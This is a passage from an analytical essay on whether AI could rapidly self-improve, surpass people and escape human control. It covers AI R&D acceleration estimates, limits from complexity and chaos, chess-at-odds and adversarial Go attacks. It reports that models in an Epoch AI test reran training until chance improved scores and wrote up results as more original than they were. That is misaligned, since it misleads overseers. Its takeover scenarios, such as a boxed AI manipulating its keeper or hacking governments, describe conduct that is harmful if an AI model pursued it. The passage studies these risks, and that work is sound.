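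Cunningham and colleagues give a somewhat lower estimate for the present. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%. They also find evidence that this gain has been rising, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold soon.

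These results conflict less than they seem to. Eth and Davidson consider a future in which AI does all the research, while the 9% figure is for a period when people still did much of it. The feedback could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough in a few years.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a lab gained a million AI researchers but no extra machines, most of them might have to wait for computing time. Much of the dispute over a software-only explosion is about how much that wait would slow research.

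*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce computing with more thought, for example by designing cleverer experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of computers limits the lab's total output no matter how many researchers it adds. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

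They tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to machines. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing and labour are easy to swap. But experiments on small models may not reveal what works in large ones, and the largest models kept growing. When they allowed for this, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

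The answer therefore depends on which of two defensible equations is used. The data include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, which is too few to show which equation is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They say this assumption could badly distort the estimate based on large experiments.

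Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a lab with AI researchers could keep increasing the number it runs. This is convincing if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers need to test ideas on something close to the latest model, better algorithms may not help, because the lab will also use them to build a bigger model. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out because it covers only the computers that run AI researchers, not the ones that run their experiments. His 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

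A shortage of computers would not rule out acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. But chip factories take years to build.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gathers the main doubts about an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass human intelligence. He thinks such a strong claim needs unusually good evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They call such sustained growth a strong assumption and note that growth in natural systems usually levels off, following an S-shaped curve.

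Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort. However, the model already includes this effect as $b$. In those fields, better crops or chips did not add much to the supply of researchers, whereas better AI would. An explosion therefore fails to follow only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the supply of AI researchers.

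He also expects bottlenecks, since a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. Economic analysis largely supports him. Cunningham and colleagues show that if AI speeds up only some parts of AI development, the likely result is a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts limit progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. An explosion would require AI to be good at nearly every part of AI research, not just very good at programming.

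Thorstad's most original objection distinguishes better software from greater intelligence. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting. If intelligence works the same way, exponentially better software would make AI only gradually smarter.

But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly but its odds of beating that opponent grow exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, as the attempts to define AGI show, so neither Thorstad nor his opponents can measure its growth rate directly. It is safer to ask when a system could do particular things, such as outperform a research institute.

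Thorstad's remaining objection is that physical limits would eventually stop the growth. They certainly would, but premise (3) only requires growth to last until AI reaches superintelligence. His arguments weaken the prediction of endless acceleration more than the prediction of a few very fast years.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked there for eleven weeks and published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They then used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the pace of progress since October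 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

Progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up was well above some expectations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

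Outsiders can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The published figure also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applied to other work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

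METR has also run an experiment, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different years. It gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from changing the model alone. But this was a pilot on a single task with an unusually clear measure of success.

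A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Her rough estimate is ten times, because new ideas have also become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

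Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, takes this as a sign that progress could soon become very fast, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation also supports the sceptics, because if researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, most of the extra effort is already being lost to bottlenecks and harder problems.

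Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this sort of acceleration. As Cotra explains it, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's findings, published the same week, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is too close to two, and too uncertain, to establish whether it had.

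However, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff described "signs of life". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

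OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting known methods. The figure would be 35% without counting how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 came up with a technique that did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the published human technique, did better but still did not match it.

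Agents have had similar trouble with other open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study that gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These tests fit METR's findings better than one might expect, because AI can make human researchers much faster at building and running experiments while people still choose the questions and throw out the bad answers. In terms of the model, $L$ is not yet proportional to $A$, because part of the work still depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly. The tests covered only two models on one technique and agents on two papers. Their results will also go out of date quickly, since Owen and Bye report that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

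### If the rise takes decades

Premise (3), as Leahy and colleagues state it, holds only if $r$ is above 1, or something else speeds progress up, once AI can do all of AI research. The evidence makes this plausible but does not establish it. If $r$ is below 1 and computing power is a bottleneck, the "soon" in the premise is probably wrong.

The argument can work without that word, because premises (4) to (6) do not depend on how long the rise takes. Even with $r$ at 0.7, software in the example above becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 27 years, with no new computers and no human researchers. Better chips and larger budgets would shorten that. To refute the premise, a sceptic has to show that progress would stop near human level, not merely slow down.

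The speed of this change does affect how much people could do about it. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a year, developers would have to rely on the safety methods they already had, and a law that took two years to pass would come too late. Over thirty years, researchers could study several generations of AI systems somewhat more capable than people and correct mistakes found in the early ones. They might not use the time well, but the claim that they could never learn to control superintelligent systems would need a stronger argument.

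A slow rise would also give governments many chances to stop it, as ControlAI wants them to. The slower version of premise (3) therefore also assumes that nobody halts development for long enough to matter. That is easy to believe over one year, but assuming it over thirty means predicting the political decisions of several countries and a great many companies.

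## How far above people a machine could rise

A long rise in capability could still end only a little above human level. Premise (4) is that the ceiling is instead high enough for superintelligence to become godlike compared with people. Whether that is plausible depends on what "godlike" means.

### Three meanings of "godlike"

"Godlike" could mean that a system knows everything and can do anything. The speed of light and the limits of logic, among other things, make this impossible. The word could also mean that a system outperforms all of humanity at every intellectual task, which is close to DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. Taken literally, this is also impossible, because no system can outperform a person who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Or it could mean only that a system is so far ahead of people that they can neither understand what it does nor resist it.

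The argument needs only the last and weakest of these meanings. A system that could not forecast next month's weather might still be far better than people at finding security holes or designing weapons. Proving that no machine can be all-powerful therefore would not refute premise (4).

In premise (4), "resist" should mean only that people would lose any contest that intellectual skill alone decided, because premise (5) deals with power.

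Mathematics has a recent example of work that people could not follow. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had found the 17-million-line proof with a mathematician's guidance. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. But the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own computer checks, also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later and would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed. People may therefore fail to follow a system only because nobody has yet produced a shorter explanation.

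A person with enough paper and time could in principle work through anything a computer does, but a machine's thinking could still be beyond human understanding in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of computation, illustrates this with an ant that could perhaps understand human civilization if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, which no ant will ever have.

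### Limits on any machine

Genewein and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* lists six kinds of limit that apply even to superintelligence. The examples here are partly theirs:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal can travel faster than light |
| Real time | An experiment on living things takes as long as they take to grow |
| Physical manipulation | Building a factory takes time, energy and materials |
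| Ignorance | No instrument measures with perfect precision |
| Computational complexity | Some problems take too many steps for any computer |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop |

Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

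The physical limits on computing are probably far above human level. Physics sets a minimum energy for each step in which a computer erases information. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, collects estimates of how much computing a brain does. Estimates based on counting the signals between neurons range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. A computer working at the physical minimum could do about 10²² or more per second with the same power as a brain, at least 100,000 times as many. Some estimates that model the brain in finer detail are much higher, so the margin is uncertain. But machines can also use far more power than a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and developers are investing in data centres that use a billion watts.

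### Problems that take too many steps

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The best known exact methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so each extra city doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more cities in the same time, and one a million times faster only twenty more.

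Most researchers believe that no quick, exact method exists for problems like this, but nobody has published a proof. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) explains that this question, known as P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose proposed answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It has been open since 1971 and was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation that AI companies were withholding dangerous results.

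AI has already changed what is known about the limits of computation. The exponential time hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the hypothesis false. The result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and it has no practical use for 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm still tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

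A month later, AI proved a different limit. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes separate proofs, released by Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, that VP and VNP are different. The question is an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate a quantity called the permanent from a large grid of numbers, so no machine will find one, however capable it becomes.

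Some critics argue from computational complexity that machines can never get far ahead of people. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs their argument, most real tasks are computationally hard, so even the best machine can solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and solving these brings only slightly larger rewards.

Both steps are weak. The theory mostly concerns exact solutions in the worst case, which few people need. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that programs have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and that by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. No delivery company would pay much to remove the last 0.05%. A small advantage can also bring large rewards by deciding a contest, as when a sprinter who is 2% faster than everyone else wins nearly every race.

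*10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. This claim is too strong, because modern encryption depends on problems that are hard in nearly every case, and a nearly correct key is useless. A superintelligence might well be unable to decrypt a properly encrypted file by calculation, but it would have other options. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the US National Security Agency gets around encryption by tapping cables, stealing keys and planting hardware in computers on their way to customers.

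### Forecasts that break down

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a simple case, in which a ball bounces between three round discs on a flat table without friction. Each disc has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm wide. Two balls on almost the same path hit a disc's curved edge at slightly different angles, so they move apart, and by the next disc the distance between them is at least five times as large. After $N$ bounces, a starting error of $e_0$ has become

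$$e_N = 5^N e_0$$

Once the error reaches about 2 cm, nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Solving for $N$ gives the number of bounces that one can predict:

| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom (0.0000001 mm) | 11.9 |

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the prediction by only 1.4 bounces, because $\log 10 / \log 5$ is about 1.4. A millionfold gain, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine. Quantum mechanics prevents much greater precision, so even a perfect reasoner could not predict more than about twelve bounces.

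The weather is chaotic too. AI Impacts estimates that it can be predicted about ten days ahead, after which historical averages are a better guide than a detailed simulation. That limit may change as models improve, but each extra day requires much more precise measurements of today's atmosphere.

Heninger's account of professional pinball suggests that people can plan a consistently good strategy for something they cannot predict, although he concludes the opposite. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so they rarely need to know what it would do among the discs.

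Controlling a chaotic system can also be much easier than predicting it, if the controller can keep intervening. Suppose a player could nudge the ball back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path after every second bounce. The error would grow to about 2.5 mm between nudges, and the ball could stay among the discs indefinitely. People deal with the weather similarly, by building roofs and drains that work whatever happens.

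Chaos rules out plans that depend on a single small action. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI locked in a box makes one remark to its keeper, who then speaks to someone else in a slightly different tone. This starts a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. No system could foresee such a chain. To reach a particular outcome in a chaotic world, a system has to keep watching events and adjusting its actions, which requires lasting access and gives people more chances to notice.

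### Experiments that take time

Suppose a superintelligence were testing whether a drug slows ageing. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so following them from birth to death would take that long no matter how fast the system thinks. Following people would take decades.

The system could reduce the delay by running many trials at once, looking for early signs of ageing or getting more out of published results. It could also replace some experiments with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues note that some systems, such as living organisms, economies and societies, cannot be simulated precisely enough.

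The time it takes to run experiments in the physical world is probably the most important practical limit on sudden, godlike feats. It matters least for work done entirely inside computers. A system looking for security holes can test an idea in seconds by running a program, so a machine could get much further ahead of people in hacking than in medicine before anyone had time to react.

### The ideal agent

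A better reasoner would learn more from each experiment, and theory can define the most that any reasoner could learn. The ideal that Genewein and colleagues place at the top of their scale of intelligence is an agent called AIXI, which works in three steps:

1. It treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a possible description of its own, and gives simpler ones more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
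2. After each observation, it uses the rules of probability to update those weights.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected reward over the long run, which sometimes means exploring to find out more.

No agent can do better than AIXI on average across all these environments, although another agent might beat it in any particular one. Even AIXI starts out ignorant of its surroundings and has to learn about them. If it had to guess how many heads two fair coins would show, it would win only half the rounds, the same as a person who always guessed one.

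No computer can run AIXI. Setting its weights exactly would require considering infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify all the ones that never stop. Genewein and colleagues explain that practical programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that crude approximations would need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

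Machines cannot run AIXI, so they cannot be perfect, but that doesn't mean their limit is near human level. Brains cannot run AIXI either, and nobody knows how far below it they are.

### Headroom in different fields

How far machines could surpass people depends on how much room for improvement there is above the best human performance. AI Impacts calls this "headroom", and it varies enormously between fields.

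Machines have no room to surpass people at noughts and crosses, since most children learn to force a draw. They have a lot of room in chess, where the best program has been stronger than the best person since 1997 and programs have improved a great deal since then. Machines can also have little room to surpass people at a task because it is too hard for both, such as predicting a pinball's twentieth bounce.

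Hurricane forecasting has some room for improvement. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. According to the meteorologist Michael Lowry, through early September the model also predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, but only matched them on storm strength. An extra day is valuable to a city that has to evacuate. A gain of this size is also what one would expect in a chaotic system, where even a much better forecaster can see only modestly further ahead.

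Machines have more room to surpass people in mathematics than many expected, though nobody knows how much is left. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems are so hard that people who can push back the boundary "need never fear for lack of work". But two companies' AI systems solved the VP versus VNP problem on the same day, and researchers had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

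Persuasion is harder to judge. In theory, a superintelligence could simulate someone's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the person whichever worked. AI Impacts doubts that this is possible, because networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Where they do, even a near-perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second. Such chaos would also make it harder to find an image or phrase that reliably produced a particular response in that person.

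Con artists and advertisers persuade people without simulating anyone, by relying on regularities in how people react. A system that talked to millions of people could learn those regularities better than any salesman. AI Impacts suggests checking how far people have managed to brainwash one another. That would be a useful start, but the record of human persuaders wouldn't show what the best possible persuader could do.

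It is also uncertain how far a machine could surpass people at political strategy. AI Impacts discusses an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, the opposite of what one might expect if intelligence mattered most for long-term strategy. They conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

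The data only weakly support that conclusion. Politicians and chief executives also need charisma, and if the most charismatic candidates are not the cleverest, these jobs will go to less clever people even if intelligence helps in them. The comparison also covers only the human range, so it provides little evidence about a system far outside it. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that the difference in skill may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero.

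### How much comfort the limits give

People are subject to all of these limits too. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would not have to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people. Such an opponent could win without being perfect. The best chess programs cannot examine every possible game, but no person can beat them.

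Limits that slow a system down or force it to act in the open are more reassuring. If a system needs years of experiments to develop a weapon, or has to keep correcting a plan as events unfold, people have time to detect what it is doing and a chance to cut off its access. They might still fail to control it, but these limits make an instant and invisible takeover much less plausible.

Machines have little room to outperform people in some fields, but this is less reassuring than it seems because a system could choose where to compete. Good pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. Similarly, a system that could not predict how a government would respond to a threat might avoid making threats and instead break into the government's computers, where it could predict the results much better.

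Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. The evidence from mathematics and chess supports them, and nothing in the theory of computation sets a limit just above human ability. Premise (4) is therefore plausible in its weakest sense, at least for work that a system can do and test inside a computer, but it is still a guess for persuasion and politics.

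## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A machine could outdo people at every kind of intellectual work and still be unable to stop someone from unplugging it. Premise (5), that people cannot control something far more capable than they are, therefore depends on both the rule that powerful entities control weaker ones and the assumption that the more intelligent party ends up more powerful. People who believe the second assumption usually cite animals, chess or the conquest of empires.

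### People and other animals

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide how much forest chimpanzees have left. Other species have fared worse. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted the moa, a group of large flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries. Hunters killed the last known Steller's sea cows less than thirty years after a naturalist first saw the species in 1741. Much earlier, most of the large animals of Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, though researchers disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed.

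All of these cases involve the same dominant species, humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, points out that chimpanzees also live alongside leopards, which sometimes kill them. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a region controls it. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees ought to have at least some control over leopards. Humans seem instead to have crossed a threshold that no other animal has.

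Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that this threshold was cultural. People have language, and each generation builds on the tools and knowledge of the last. Chimpanzees still beat individual people at some tests of working memory. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as people do now, but they had nobody to teach them. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. A reader of the forum post cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of European explorers who, despite their large brains and good educations, often died in places where the local people knew how to live.

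Vinding may date the human advantage too late, since hunters drove the moa to extinction without metal or writing. But they had ocean-going canoes, fire and hunting methods that no single person could have invented, so the extinctions still support his view that accumulated culture made the difference.

If Vinding is right, a brilliant machine with no knowledge and no helpers would be more like a person raised by chimpanzees than like a modern society. Today's AI systems are in a much better position, because developers train them on more text than anyone could read, and copies of a system can share what they learn. Vinding would reply that a species can acquire cumulative culture only once, and that doing the same thing faster is a difference of degree.

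Differences of degree can be decisive, which weakens that reply. Another reader of the forum post imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to find the world overwhelming after a few of those days. People could be in that position if fast AI systems did most of the world's research. At first, however, most of the knowledge available to an AI system is human knowledge, which people can use too. The system gains an advantage over them only when it discovers things they don't learn, or acts on shared knowledge faster than they can.

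People also protect animals. For example, they have banned most commercial whaling, and some whale populations have recovered well. This is a good reason to doubt that a stronger party always destroys a weaker one, which matters for premise (6). It doesn't count against premise (5), because the whales had no say in the ban and their survival depends on what people want.

### The odds of an upset at chess

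Chess is a purer test because both sides start with the same pieces. *The Compendium*, as a LessWrong reader quoted it, gave an average player rated 1200 a one-in-a-million chance against a grandmaster rated 2500 and essentially no chance against the best program, rated 3600.

These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. The weaker player's expected score per game is

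$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

where $D$ is the gap in ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Gap in ratings | Weaker player's expected score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 11 | 1600 against 2000 |
| 700 | 1 in 57 | Roughly the best person against perfect play, on an estimate that Vinding cites |
| 1,300 | About 1 in 1,800 | 1200 against 2500 |
| 2,400 | About 1 in a million | 1200 against 3600 |

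*The Compendium* therefore overstates the grandmaster's advantage more than 500-fold. Its figure of one in a million is correct for the amateur's chance against the program. The mistake hardly affects the argument, since someone who loses 1,799 games out of 1,800 has no realistic hope of winning an important one. The formula is also unreliable at such large rating gaps.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes an equal start. In a conflict between people and a new AI system, people would begin with the armies, the power stations and the computers that the system runs on. Chess players have long been able to study unequal starts by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

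### Chess without a queen

For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal played Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. titotal is rated about 1100, so the Elo formula gives them odds of 1 in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten.

titotal's simple method was to avoid gross mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, so titotal's advantage grows from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

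When Stockfish played without two bishops, titotal won two games out of four. When it played without a rook, Stockfish won about twenty games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about thirty more games to win. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had generally won back the difference. A larger army would likewise not help people who could not use it before the conflict was decided.

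titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources will beat any advantage in intelligence. That must be right at the extreme, since nobody can win with a bare king. But Stockfish was the wrong program for estimating how large the advantage has to be. It chooses moves that would work best against a perfect opponent, so it has little reason to set a trap that only a person would fall for.

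Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play without some of its pieces. According to a reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained it against neural networks that imitate human players, so it learned which mistakes people make. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that when the program starts without its queen, a person must now be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with it in blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes.

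Even the world's best players find it difficult to beat the chess engine Leela when it gives up material at the start. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) records three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest fast chess players in the world. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes the result of a match against the chess streamer Levy Rozman, an international master. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower time limit, and only one player, Jeffery Xiong, scored more than half the points.

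| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute each) | Match drawn |
| Queen | Rozman | Blitz | Rozman won 3–2 |
| Queen for a knight | Xiong | Blitz | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes or more each | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

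The Jerusalem games are the best evidence, because the organisers ruled out cheating and paid prizes for wins and draws. Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people move on to something harder once they start to win regularly, and that many copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual.

The extra time helped people a great deal against the chess engine Leela. Starting without one of its rooks, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz games against some of the world's top fifty players, but only 2321 in slow games against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela played at blitz speed both times. The people who won steered towards simple endings, and they scored at least 97% on a standard measure of accuracy in every win.

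Leela's progress also shows that reasoning harder doesn't help if it starts from a false picture of the opponent. *Search-contempt* (2025) explains that developers used to limit Leela to about 800 positions per move when it started without its queen, because looking at more made it play worse. A longer search found the perfect reply to each trap, so the program stopped setting traps that people would have missed. A search method that allows for a fallible opponent added about 150 rating points against people online. By analogy, a machine that understood people well could make more of a weak position than one that was only brilliant at mathematics.

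Almost anyone can beat Leela if its handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about fifteen normal games of chess, beat it after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

In chess, extra pieces help a skilled player more than a beginner. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to a player near international master level, but perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old. People have a lot of practice fighting one another but have never fought a superintelligence. If they turned out to be beginners at it, their armies and factories would give them less of an advantage than a simple count suggests.

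Chess also leaves out much of what makes real conflicts unpredictable. Pieces never change sides, nobody can invent a new one, and both players know that the game has begun. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the cleverer side. On the other hand, the starting imbalance could be far larger than a queen, with every army in the world on one side and a system that needs human-run power stations on the other. But this assumes that people have discovered the system's plans and agreed to fight it. One of titotal's readers objects that detecting deception also depends on intelligence.

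Chess also differs from many real conflicts in that one player's gain is always the other's loss. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests the game of chicken as a better model of many such conflicts. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both crash. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can beat a much cleverer one, whose only sensible choice is then to swerve. People could similarly commit in advance to shutting down a data centre if a system threatened them. This works only if the system believes them, and it might not deter a system that had copies elsewhere.

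### A weak program that beats strong ones

In chess at odds, the weaker side wins because it has more pieces, but in Go a weaker player has beaten superhuman programs from an equal start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any person, although it loses to human amateurs.

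The main trick for beating the Go program KataGo is to get it to arrange a large group of stones in a closed loop and then surround them. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. Wang and colleagues found that skilled people could learn the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of its games against a program using the trick.

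KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had rarely encountered such strange play. The attacking program could practise against a copy of KataGo, with no limit on how many games it lost.

Three kinds of defence have since failed to close the gap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested each one by training new attackers against it:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training. The original attacker stopped winning altogether, but further training brought its win rate back up to 92%.
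- Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo coped well with every earlier attacker, but a new one beat it in 81% of games, after less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. The trick worked on that too.

Researchers found a new weakness in the Go program KataGo, which makes it give away two stones for no good reason. Defences have made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, by the research group FAR.AI, describes an attacker that wins 65% of its games against a KataGo network from December 2023 when KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% when it examines sixteen times as many.

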